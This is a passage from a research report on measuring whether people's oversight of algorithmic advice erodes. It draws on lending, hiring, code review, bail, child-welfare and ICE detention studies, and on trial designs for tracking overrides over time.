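US lenders report the mortgage applications they receive under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which is intended to help detect discrimination. Since 2018 they have also had to report credit scores, debts, the automated recommendation and at least one reason for every denial. Lenders that made fewer than 500 mortgages in each of the previous two years do not have to report the new fields. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removes or blurs some fields before publishing the data, to protect applicants' privacy.

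| Field | In the public data? | Use in a study of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Lender and final decision | Yes | Gives each lender's denial rate |
| Name of the automated system | Yes | Shows when a lender changes systems |
| The system's recommendation | No | Identifies overrides |
| Credit score | No | Helps to compare similar applicants |
| Debt payments relative to income | Partly in bands | Helps to compare similar applicants |
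| Loan relative to the property's value | Yes | Helps to compare similar applicants |
| Reasons for denial | Yes, except free text | Helps to separate failed checks from disagreement |
| Dates of application and decision | Year only | Lets researchers follow changes month by month |
| Loan officer's identifier | No | Lets researchers follow one person, but not the underwriter who decides |

Outside researchers can't calculate an override rate without the recommendation. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, who all worked in the Federal Reserve System, used the confidential version of the data. Even that version doesn't show how long the underwriter spent on the file, what she thought before she saw the recommendation, or whether the borrower repaid.

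Regulators could use the confidential data to check whether overrides at each lender have become rarer since 2018. They couldn't compare the results with a period before automation, because most lenders adopted these systems long before the new reporting began. Changes to the systems could also reduce overrides. Fannie Mae's system began to consider applicants' rent payment history in 2021, for example, so a later fall might mean only that underwriters no longer had to correct for that omission.

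### Repayment reveals only some of the errors

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Its records can therefore show the wrong approval recommendations that staff followed and the wrong rejection recommendations that they overrode. That isn't enough to calculate the error-catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that staff override) for either kind, because the lender doesn't know whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

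| The system's mistake | Underwriter overrides it | Underwriter accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a borrower who would default | Nobody sees the default she prevented | The lender sees the default |
| Rejects a borrower who would repay | The lender sees the repayment | Nobody sees the repayment it lost |

If defaults rise among loans that the system recommended, underwriters may be catching fewer of its mistakes, or the system may be making more of them. The lender can't tell which from repayment alone, because it doesn't know how many bad loans the underwriters stopped.

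Bhutta and colleagues partly get around this by comparing lenders. They measured each lender's strictness by how often it denied White applicants, after adjusting for the recommendation and other recorded risks. They then matched 48 lenders to public data on government-backed loans and counted how many of each lender's borrowers fell at least 60 days behind within a year. Stricter lenders had fewer borrowers who fell behind, even after adjustment for credit scores, debts and property values. Underwriters at these lenders seem to have used their extra denials on riskier applicants, since denying people at random would not have made the remaining borrowers any safer.

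Most of the denials could still have been wrong. Suppose the system recommends approving 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom would fall behind. A strict lender denies 70, including 10 of those 50. The share of its borrowers who fall behind drops from 5% to 4.3%, but 60 of the 70 people it turned away would have paid on time. Stricter lenders may also differ in other ways, such as how quickly they contact a borrower who misses a payment.

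### When does human judgement improve lending?

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment that varied how much freedom lenders had to depart from a recommendation. The lenders were 428 companies that let their business customers pay later. All of them used a service called Credit2B, whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the companies could adjust the recommended limit with a slider. Credit2B told them to use the slider to add their own expertise and private information.

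The system didn't save the slider's position, so the researchers measured overrides by how far the amount a customer owed differed from the recommended limit. If the limit is $10,000 and the customer owes $6,000, the deviation is 40%, whether the lender reduced the limit or the customer ordered less. The researchers assume that customers borrow as much as they can because the credit carries no interest. Because the slider was randomly assigned, ordinary changes in orders should also affect both groups equally. Deviations averaged 62% across the sample, and they grew 18% more among companies with the slider than among those without it.

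Late payments then fell 13% more in the slider group, mostly because of private companies with no social media accounts, which the model had little information about. When many lenders competed for the same customer, the slider made late payments more common, perhaps because lenders took risks to win sales. The study followed loans for only two months after the slider's first month. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

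The slider may have worked mainly by making overrides acceptable to employers. Many companies required staff to attach the Credit2B report when approving credit, and some prohibited departures from it or required a senior manager's consent for them. Moving the slider changed the report itself, so it still matched the decision. An auditor who compared reports with decisions would have found fewer exceptions just as people were using their own judgement more. Researchers who study overrides therefore need the original recommendation, stored where users can't change it.

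Encouraging loan officers to evaluate AI recommendations critically may also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to do this.

In one experiment with car loans, more human involvement produced worse results. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, report that a lender randomly assigned applications to an algorithm or to human underwriters. In their reported sample of 140,000 applications, the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. The experiment doesn't measure how often people override advice, because the underwriters didn't see the algorithm's recommendations.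 The results do suggest that the lender might have done better if its underwriters had seen those recommendations and followed nearly all of them.

The two experiments seem to disagree about hard cases. Human judgement helped most with obscure companies in the first and did worst on complex loans in the second. One likely reason is that a supplier has information about its customers that no model has, while a car-loan underwriter works from much the same file as the algorithm. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, and their findings fit this explanation. Loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more "soft" information, which is hard to enter in a form, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. A drop in overrides is therefore more worrying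 where staff have information that the AI lacks.

The Chinese lender's history also shows why one company's records may not be enough to measure erosion. According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a set of slides on the study, people alone made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, the AI alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers have since decided with the AI's advice. The whole company changed at once, so there were no branches still working the old way to compare. Officers who had gone more than two years without deciding on loans may also have been out of practice.

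Average profit in normal times may understate the value of human control. Khoei (2026) proposes that lenders keep human underwriters as protection against unexpected events that make a model's training data misleading, and tests this using the COVID-19 shock to US car lending. If so, an underwriter who contributes little in most years may still be worth keeping, provided she is still checking the model's output when it fails.

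### Exceptions to a hiring test

The closest older model for a study of eroding control is *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), which covers 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored job test at different locations on different dates. The jobs were in low-skilled services, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they preferred.

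The researchers used the staggered dates to measure how the test affected the quality of new hires, which they judged mainly by how long people stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because workers spent their first weeks in paid training and the median worker left after 99 days. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, according to ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*.

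Hoffman and colleagues measured overrides by counting exceptions, in which a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even when the managers had similar applicants to choose from. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful about an applicant, those who made more should have found better workers. The researchers conclude that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes. They found no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers.

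This result is about the average exception, so some exceptions may have been very good decisions. The data also don't include job offers. If a manager hired a yellow applicant because a green one had turned down an offer, she appears to have overridden the test even though she tried to follow it. Managers in places where good applicants often have better options would seem to make more exceptions and might also lose workers sooner for the same reason.

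As with medical overrides, exceptions exist only after the test arrives, so researchers can't use the staggered dates to measure how the test changed them. But the data identify each of 445 managers and the dates of their hires, so researchers could check whether managers made fewer exceptions as they gained experience with the test, and whether the remaining exceptions led to better hires. As with the radiologists' rejected flags, learning would mostly remove the bad exceptions, while automation bias would remove good and bad ones alike.

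### Code review at a software company

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of human review. Developers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague usually examines before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the engineers had doubled their output, and AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

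Review changed a great deal over the same period.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The shares fell because the number of pull requests grew faster than the amount of human review. For every 1,000 earlier pull requests, there were later about 3,100. The number with a written human comment rose from about 390 to 650, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 110 to almost 1,000. The number of reviewers grew by only half, and the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. People seem to have been about as thorough as before in total, but they covered a much smaller part of the work.

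The company had more code than its reviewers could handle, so it sent some to automated review and eventually to automatic approval. This loss of control differs from automation bias, because reviewers did not single out AI-written code for less scrutiny. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were no less likely to get a human review. A study that measured only how individual reviewers behave could miss most of the change.

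Developers started using AI tools in different months, and the researchers used this to estimate the effect on output, but not on review. They compared each developer's output before and after starting with that of colleagues whose AI use didn't change. A basic regression gave an increase of about 42%, while two newer estimators gave about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The figures on review coverage are company-wide trends with no comparison group, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing developers would not fix this, because they all share the same reviewers. When one developer doubles her output with AI, colleagues who don't use it also wait longer for reviews or get quicker ones.

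The study doesn't measure whether reviewers caught fewer mistakes. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes after the mandate than before it, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But somebody has to notice a mistake before reversing it, and the researchers had no data on defects, outages or how hard the code had become to maintain. They could learn more by having experienced developers re-examine a random sample of changes from both periods.

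### Gaming an AI-use target

Usage logs can exaggerate how much people rely on AI if their employer sets a target. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month, with fines for repeated failure. Among employees who used the assistant, 12% sent exactly 200 and only 5% sent more than 220. Of all queries, 31% were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

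In July 2025 headquarters sent a memo halving the target, but branches interpreted it differently. Nineteen branches switched at once, eight switched later in the year and 15 kept the old target through December. The researchers compared branches that had switched with those that hadn't. Employees sent 29 fewer queries a month under the lower target, and 26 of those 29 were repeated or off-task. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

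Gong and colleagues used a permutation test to see whether chance could explain these results. They shuffled the real switching dates among the branches 1,000 times and estimated the effect again each time. The estimates from the shuffled dates centred on zero, and the real estimates for queries and sales were far out in the tails. This is more convincing with 42 branches than with the handful of sites in many AI rollouts, but the sales figures come from only eight branches, so that result is less secure.

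The test assumes that any branch could just as easily have had any other branch's switch date. The confusion over the memo makes this fairly plausible, and the branches' earlier characteristics didn't predict when they switched. But branches that switched had averaged 88 queries per employee a month beforehand, compared with 67 at those that never did. The gap could be due to chance, or managers who saw more AI use may have been quicker to relax the target.

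The study provides little direct evidence about human review, because it doesn't include data on whether employees used, checked or rejected the AI's answers. Its main lesson for measuring control is that people can query an AI often while barely relying on it. If researchers had treated these employees as heavy users, they might have found no loss of skill and wrongly concluded that relying on AI is harmless. A company that set a quota for overrides would create a similar problem, since staff could meet the quota by rejecting good advice in cases that hardly mattered.

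## What can court, welfare and other government records show?

Many US courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or get arrested again if released before trial. Most of the tools are simpler than today's AI. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these scores, found that most appear to rely on older statistical methods and a few facts such as age and criminal history. But judges are in the same position as anyone else with an AI advisor. They can ignore a score, just as employees who must make a set number of AI queries can ignore the answers.

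### Judges in Kentucky went back to their old habits

In 2011 court officers in Kentucky used a checklist to score defendants' risk. Facts such as an earlier missed court date or a pending case added points, and the total put the defendant at low risk (0–5), moderate risk (6–13) or high risk (14–24). An officer then described the case to a judge over the phone, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. Officers could leave out the risk level until June 2011, when a new law required them to report it. The law also recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

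In the following months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept's (2020) account of a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of this effect had faded. Stevenson attributed this to judges "going back to their prior ways".

Judges reasserted their own discretion, which is the opposite of erosion. If they had gradually come to defer to the recommendation, its effect should have grown instead. They did not necessarily examine cases more closely, because a judge can also set money bail out of habit.

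*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) covers about 131,000 Kentucky cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the state used this exact checklist. The 2016 figures therefore come from after the state changed tools, which may explain part of the fade.

To separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score, Albright used difference-in-differences, comparing cases by risk level rather than by site. Starting in June 2011, low-risk and moderate-risk cases got a recommendation and high-risk cases did not, so the high-risk cases show what else changed at the time. By this measure, decisions not to require money bail became 50% more common in low-risk and moderate-risk cases.

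Part of that rise might have come from judges learning the risk level for the first time. Albright tested this at the boundary between low and moderate risk. The recommendation is the same on both sides, so a jump in bail decisions there must come from the risk level itself. The size of the jump before the law suggested that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

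A recommendation that gave judges almost no new information therefore changed many decisions. Albright's explanation is that it protects judges from blame. If someone they release then commits a crime, they can point out that the state recommended release. Radiologists who worry about lawsuits have a similar reason to agree with an AI.

Even when the judges complied most, they must have overridden the recommendation of lenient bail in roughly half of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. These groups made up about 90% of cases, but only 32% of all cases received lenient bail before the law. At most 36% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants therefore received it then, and a 50% rise would bring that to about 53%.

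In Virginia, judges receive a risk score when they sentence people for felonies, and the lowest-risk defendants get a recommendation for diversion, meaning a punishment other than prison or jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the score influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But judges overrode 57% of the recommendations for diversion and 27% of those against it, according to figures quoted in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025).

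The score's influence in Virginia also declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this should calm fears of automation bias in courts, but they call for more studies that track overrides over the years. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which compares the two states, found tremendous variation in how closely judges followed the tools. Statewide averages hide this variation, so a minority of judges could be deferring more each year while average deference falls.

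### Are judges right to override the score?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool recommended releasing 84% of defendants and detaining 16%. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those for release and over half of those for detention. For every 1,000 defendants, judges detained about 100 whom the tool recommended releasing and released about 80 whom it recommended detaining.

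To test whether these overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same level of leniency. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, for example, they would compare those 80 with the 80 the algorithm ranked as safest. If more of the judge's 80 missed court or were arrested, the judge's departures from the ranking made things worse. The researchers could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so they estimated this from similar cases that had been assigned, almost at random, to more lenient judges.

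On average, the judges' overrides led to 24 more people missing court or getting arrested for every 1,000 released. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, so the judges were probably not just pursuing a different goal.

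The most useful finding for measuring control is that the skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so no one could have told the two groups apart by their override rates. The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, while the unskilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

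More overrides can also be a bad sign, even though they might look like judges taking back control. After a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain other defendants who were low-risk. Misconduct among the people they released did not detectably change.

Researchers could detect erosion by repeating this method every year and checking whether the best judges lose their advantage over the algorithm. But the study has only 62 judges, so the best 10% are about six people. The data also start late. They run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, though the city had provided risk scores since the mid-2000s, so any early loss of skill would have happened before the data begin.

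### A software fault in child-welfare screening

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on records such as the family's earlier contact with child services. If the score for a child's predicted risk of being taken into care reaches 18, the tool labels the report for mandatory investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

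After the launch, the county discovered the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs. Database queries were wrongly returning zeros, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores screeners should have seen and compared them with the scores they did see. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In a later version of the paper, published under almost the same title, Fogliato and colleagues call such decisions "corrective overrides".

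This is rare evidence from real work that people override wrong advice more often than right advice. It resembles a test with planted errors, except that these errors were accidental. The screeners had a good chance of noticing them because they had the caller's account and could look at the family's records. They might have done much worse if they had seen only the score.

Most of the errors were small, however, and a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have calculated. A screener could reject a miscalculated score and still make a bad decision about the child. The recalculated scores also used some information that emerged later, such as a change in who the suspected abuser was. If an investigation uncovered facts that raised the recalculated score, the screener who ordered the investigation would appear to have caught an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues think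 that this later information had little effect on the scores compared with the false zeros.

Screeners may have corrected for racial disparities as well as software faults. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the same tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than the workers' decisions. Discretion seems to have had the opposite effect in Virginia. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Black defendants there tended to get longer sentences than the sentencing tool's advice implied.

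Records of what staff say to each other can show influence that their decisions don't. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a risk score. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the team's decision. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and explained away scores they disagreed with, for instance by saying the tool gave too much weight to the family's past.

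If researchers had only compared scores with decisions, they would have counted every match as possible deference. The transcripts show that most teams reached their own view. But the county had just introduced the tool, and the staff knew a camera was recording them. Recording the same kind of meeting three years later would show whether discussions had become shorter and people had started to mention the score before the facts of the case.

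### Advisors who know more than the software

Georgia State University uses software to flag students who may drop out, and its advisors decide how to help them. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,269 meetings that five advisors held with students in an intensive advising programme. After each meeting, the advisor recorded which of 20 possible steps she had taken, such as telling the student to change courses or see a careers counsellor.

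The researchers wanted to know whether the advisors were using information that an algorithm would not have. They compared students who would look the same to the software and checked whether those who received a certain kind of help later had different grades or chances of staying enrolled. They found such differences for five kinds of help. From this, they estimate that advisors plausibly used their knowledge of the student to target two-thirds of their interventions. The advisors' notes support this, as they often mention money trouble, personal circumstances or career plans.

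The word "plausibly" matters because a link between help and later results has two possible explanations. The advisor may have picked the right students, or the help itself may have changed how they did. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records like these can't establish expert targeting by themselves. A few kinds of help might also have passed by chance, since each test carries a 5% risk of a false positive.

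The study can't show how often advisors overrode the software. The researchers had detailed records of what advisors did but could not obtain the risk levels the software had shown them. Even with those risk levels, a trend over the four years might have reflected changes in staff, because the programme had only three advisors at a time and two of them left.

### Officers who almost never reject advice to detain

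The most complete government record of overrides comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Since 2012, its officers have used software that recommends whether to detain or release an immigrant whose case is pending. For *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) obtained data on 1.4 million of these assessments through a freedom-of-information request. The data include the software's recommendation and version, and whether officers and supervisors disagreed.

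In the year after the November 2012 election, the rate at which officers disagreed with the software fell from 30% to just over 15%. The software did not change during that time, so a better algorithm can't explain the fall. The fall is about as large as the one among the radiologists who got used to the lung-clot AI, and equally hard to interpret. Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers may have been adjusting to the system.

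The government also adjusted the software to the officers, repeatedly adding, removing and reweighting risk factors to reduce disagreement. It produced 19 versions in about four years, and disagreement eventually fell to about 4%. This agreement was not deference, because the officers' preferences had partly shaped the advice. Disagreement then more than tripled, to almost 14%, as the 2016 election approached. The officers' union had endorsed Donald Trump, and the researchers believe that some officers were using overrides to express opposition to the Obama administration's policies.

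On 5 June 2017 ICE changed the software so that it could no longer recommend release, only detention or referral to a supervisor. Releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Hausman compared decisions just before and just after the change, which largely rules out slower changes, such as a shift in who was arrested, as the cause. The software now recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, but officers were only slightly more likely than before to reject that advice. When they ordered a release, supervisors overruled them more often than before.

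Officers' formal authority had not changed. "Final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers," a spokesman said, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. Yet an edit to the risk assessment software halved the number of people they released. This is strong evidence that a recommendation can determine what people decide even when they keep the final say. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, because the officers may have understood the edit as an instruction from their managers. Hausman thinks the officers' lack of independence may explain why they behave so differently from judges.

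Until 2019, Poland's labour offices used a questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups. Here too, staff could change the computer's result but rarely did.

A single override rate would hide the most striking pattern in these records.

| System | Lenient advice overridden | Harsh advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail after June 2011 | Roughly half | The tool gave none |
| Virginia sentencing | 57% | 27% |
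| Bail in the mid-Atlantic city | 12% | Over half |
| ICE detention before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost never |

Suppose ICE officers reject 60% of their software's release recommendations and none of its detention recommendations. If the software recommends release in 20% of cases, the overall override rate is 12%. If it stops recommending release, the rate drops to zero, even though the officers' attitudes haven't changed. Researchers should therefore measure overrides separately for each kind of recommendation.

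### When only disagreement needs a reason

ICE officers had to write an explanation whenever they disagreed with the software. Kentucky judges also had to give a reason for disagreeing, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to drop a high-scoring report. None of these rules required a reason when the person agreed with the software.

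A rule like this can push the override rate down even if people check every case as carefully as before. Let p be the probability, in the officer's opinion, that the recommendation is wrong. If she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, she should override when p is above 50%. Now let k be the burden of writing a reason, as a fraction of how much she cares about avoiding a mistake. She will override only if

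p − (1 − p) > k, or p > (1 + k)/2

With k = 0.3, she has to be more than 65% sure that a recommendation is wrong to override it. Suppose that out of 100 recommendations, she thinks ten are each 60% likely to be wrong and another ten are each 90% likely to be wrong. Without the rule, she overrides all 20 and, if her estimates are accurate, corrects 15 errors. With the rule, she overrides only the second ten and corrects nine. Her override rate halves and six more errors go uncorrected, even though her attention and skill haven't changed.

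Blame has a similar effect. If she expects only half as much blame for a mistake that the software recommended, she will override when 0.5p > 1 − p, so she has to be more than two-thirds sure that the software is wrong. The effects of the rule and the blame can add up, for instance if a written reason makes it easier to hold her responsible later.

The paperwork required to disagree with the software can't fully explain why ICE officers rejected almost no detention recommendations. They also had to explain rejecting a release recommendation, yet they rejected most of those. An officer who wrongly releases someone may end up in the news, but nobody can tell whether a detained person would have caused any harm. Detention is therefore safer for the officer's career, and when the software recommends it, agreeing also requires no explanation.

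Requiring a written reason for overrides discourages careless ones and gives reviewers something to check. An agency could keep these benefits without favouring agreement with the AI by asking for a reason in a random tenth of cases, selected before the officer decides. Researchers also need to know when such rules start, because if an agency introduces a new form in the same month as an AI update, a drop in overrides may come from the form.

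### Finding usable government data

Many risk scores are simple checklists, so researchers can use court records to calculate what a tool would have recommended in cases from before a court adopted it. Hospital records usually don't allow this. Albright did something similar, using defendants' recorded histories to reconstruct scores missing from Kentucky's data. This kind of after-the-fact shadow recording could provide a baseline for courts that adopted a tool and a comparison with courts that hadn't yet done so.

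Kentucky is a poor place for such a comparison because the law took effect statewide at once. The more than 40 US counties that use the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score, are better candidates. Researchers could find out when each county adopted it and calculate the scores for earlier years. Even then, court records may not show what the judge saw or heard. Kentucky's data, for example, don't include what officers told judges on the phone.

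Public registers of algorithms can help researchers find systems to study. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, British public bodies publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and the Netherlands has a national Algorithm Register. The US inventories and the Dutch register have fields for when a system came into use, and the British and Dutch records describe what part people play in the decision. But the registers describe whole systems and don't log individual overrides, and a single start date can't show which offices adopted a system first.

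Records of reversals and appeals are available in many more places, including agencies that never logged their AI's advice. But a reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. ICE supervisors overruled more releases after June 2017, probably because the agency wanted fewer releases rather than because officers had become worse at judging risk. Outside appeals are more independent but one-sided, because people who are wrongly refused a benefit may appeal, while people who wrongly receive one have no reason to.

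Appeal records would be more informative if they included what the AI had recommended in each case. If staff stop checking the AI's recommendations, appeals should succeed more often against refusals that it recommended, but not against refusals that staff made against its advice. The same pattern would appear if the AI had become less accurate, so researchers would also need to know which version of the model was used.

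The EU's AI Act will require some of this record-keeping. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 also requires the organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules and the oversight duties in Article 14 won't apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as public benefits, migration and the courts, until December 2027.

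The logging rules don't expressly require a record of what the person decided or why. They come closest for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. Six months of logs may be enough to investigate a complaint, but not to tell whether staff check less carefully in their third year with a system. To study that, an agency would need to keep recommendations and final decisions for several years, perhaps for a random sample of cases with the names removed.

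## What can randomised rollouts and planted errors add?

Even long-running logs can't show how staff would have worked if managers had sent the AI to different offices first. Randomising the order of adoption removes much of this uncertainty. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the AI, each at a randomly assigned time.

Suppose the fictional benefits agency has six sites, two of which are short of staff. Managers might give the AI to those two first, and nobody could then tell whether a later decline came from the AI or the shortage. If a lottery sets the order instead, both land among the first three only one time in five, and they are just as likely to land among the last three. Over many draws these imbalances cancel out, so parallel trends holds on average without anyone assuming it. Researchers can also test a result by swapping the adoption dates between sites, because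 every order was equally likely.

Even when the rollout is randomised, an unlucky draw can skew the results of a trial with six sites. Staff at sites waiting their turn can still use chatbots, and the comparison ends when the last site adopts. The older two-way fixed effects regression also remains unreliable.

Stepped-wedge trials of AI advice are rare. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026 and found only two that used this design. Only 51 of the 274 dealt with how the effect of advice changes as people keep using it, or lingers after they lose it. In the median trial, each person made only 28 decisions.

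### Four effects of long use

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring four effects. To define them, let Y(past, now) be the average result in one period for people with a given history of AI access. For example, Y(AI, none) is the average result for people who had the AI in every earlier period but don't have it in this one.

global = Y(AI, AI) − Y(none, none)

immediate = Y(none, AI) − Y(none, none)

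habituation = Y(AI, AI) − Y(none, AI)

skilling = Y(AI, none) − Y(none, none)

Adding the immediate and habituation effects cancels out Y(none, AI), so

global = immediate + habituation

In the earlier example, caseworkers without the AI caught 70% of the mistakes in claims. In year 3, those who had just started using it caught 65%, and those who had also used it in year 2 caught 50%. Suppose another group had the AI in year 2, lost it in year 3 and then caught 58%.

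| Effect | What it measures | At the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Having the AI all along, compared with never having it | 50 − 70 = −20 |
| Immediate | Getting the AI for the first time | 65 − 70 = −5 |
| Habituation | How earlier use changes the way people work with the AI | 50 − 65 = −15 |
| Skilling | How earlier use changes the way people work without the AI | 58 − 70 = −12 |

Of the four effects, the habituation effect is the closest to the erosion of control, and it helps to separate erosion from other changes over time. In the example, the global effect worsened from −5 points in year 2 to −20 in year 3. Habituation accounts for all 15 points, because people who started in year 3 lost 5 points in their first year, as did those who started in year 2. If a new claim form had made the AI less helpful to everyone, the year 3 starters might have lost 9 points instead. Habituation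 would then account for 11 of the 15 points and the form for the other 4.

The effects can also have opposite signs. If the AI helps people at first but habituation is negative, they may have come to rely on it too much, or tired of it and started to ignore good advice. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing staff to find out which. An organisation that stores the AI's recommendations for everyone, including people who can't see them, can also calculate the effects separately for the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong. Over-reliance makes people worse on the cases the AI gets wrong, while ignoring the AI makes them worse on the cases it gets right.

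Wang and Baiocchi interpret a negative skilling effect as deskilling but, as in the colonoscopy studies, the effect may also include careless habits that people carry over into work without the AI.

### Starting late and stopping early

An ordinary stepped-wedge trial can't measure the skilling effect, because nobody who gets the AI loses it. Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose a "double wedge", which randomly assigns people to four groups. One group has the AI throughout the trial and another never has it. People in the third start without it and get it at staggered dates, while people in the fourth start with it and lose it at staggered dates.

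Suppose the agency runs the trial for five months with 100 caseworkers in ten equal groups. One group always has the AI, one never does, four groups get it in months 2 to 5, and four lose it in months 2 to 5. In month 3, researchers can compare four kinds of people:

| History by month 3 | Caseworkers |
|---|---|
| Has had the AI every month | 30 |
| Has never had it | 30 |
| Got it this month | 10 |
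| Lost it this month | 10 |

The global effect is the difference between the first two rows. The immediate effect is the difference between people who just got the AI and people who have never had it. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have always had the AI and those who just got it, and the skilling effect is the difference between people who just lost the AI and those who never had it.

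Fewer people have an unbroken history each month, and by month 5 only 20 of the 100 caseworkers contribute to the estimate of the global effect. A simple trial that gave half of them the AI throughout would use all 100, but it couldn't measure the other three effects. Unequal groups would also be better than equal ones, and Wang and Baiocchi derive the sizes that minimise the worst-case total error.

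The design assumes that caseworkers don't influence each other, which is doubtful if they share an office. The agency could assign whole sites to the groups instead, but a five-month trial would then need at least ten sites. The design also assumes that the AI stays the same throughout. An agency could delay an update for five months, but probably not for three years.

### Randomising case by case

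About a fifth of the trials in the review randomised individual decisions, so the same person saw advice on some cases and not on others. This design is efficient because each person serves as her own comparison, but its estimates are wrong if her habits depend on how often she has seen the AI's advice.

Wang and Baiocchi show this with a simple model of automation bias, in which people agree with the advice more often the more of it they have seen. Suppose seeing advice on every case would eventually raise a person's agreement with it by 20 percentage points, on top of any immediate effect. In a long trial that shows advice on half the cases, that rise would be only 10 points.

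If the AI is right 90% of the time, full use would raise the person's accuracy by 18 points through the cases the AI gets right and lower it by 2 through the cases it gets wrong. The net gain from habituation would be 16 points, but the trial would show only 8, because advice on half the cases forms only half the habit. The trial would also understate the loss of control. On the cases the AI gets wrong, the error-catch rate would fall by 20 points under full use but by only 10 in the trial.

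The model assumes no skilling effect, meaning that using the AI doesn't change how well people decide without it. If people also get worse at the cases without advice, the AI looks better than it is, because it is being compared with their weakened performance.

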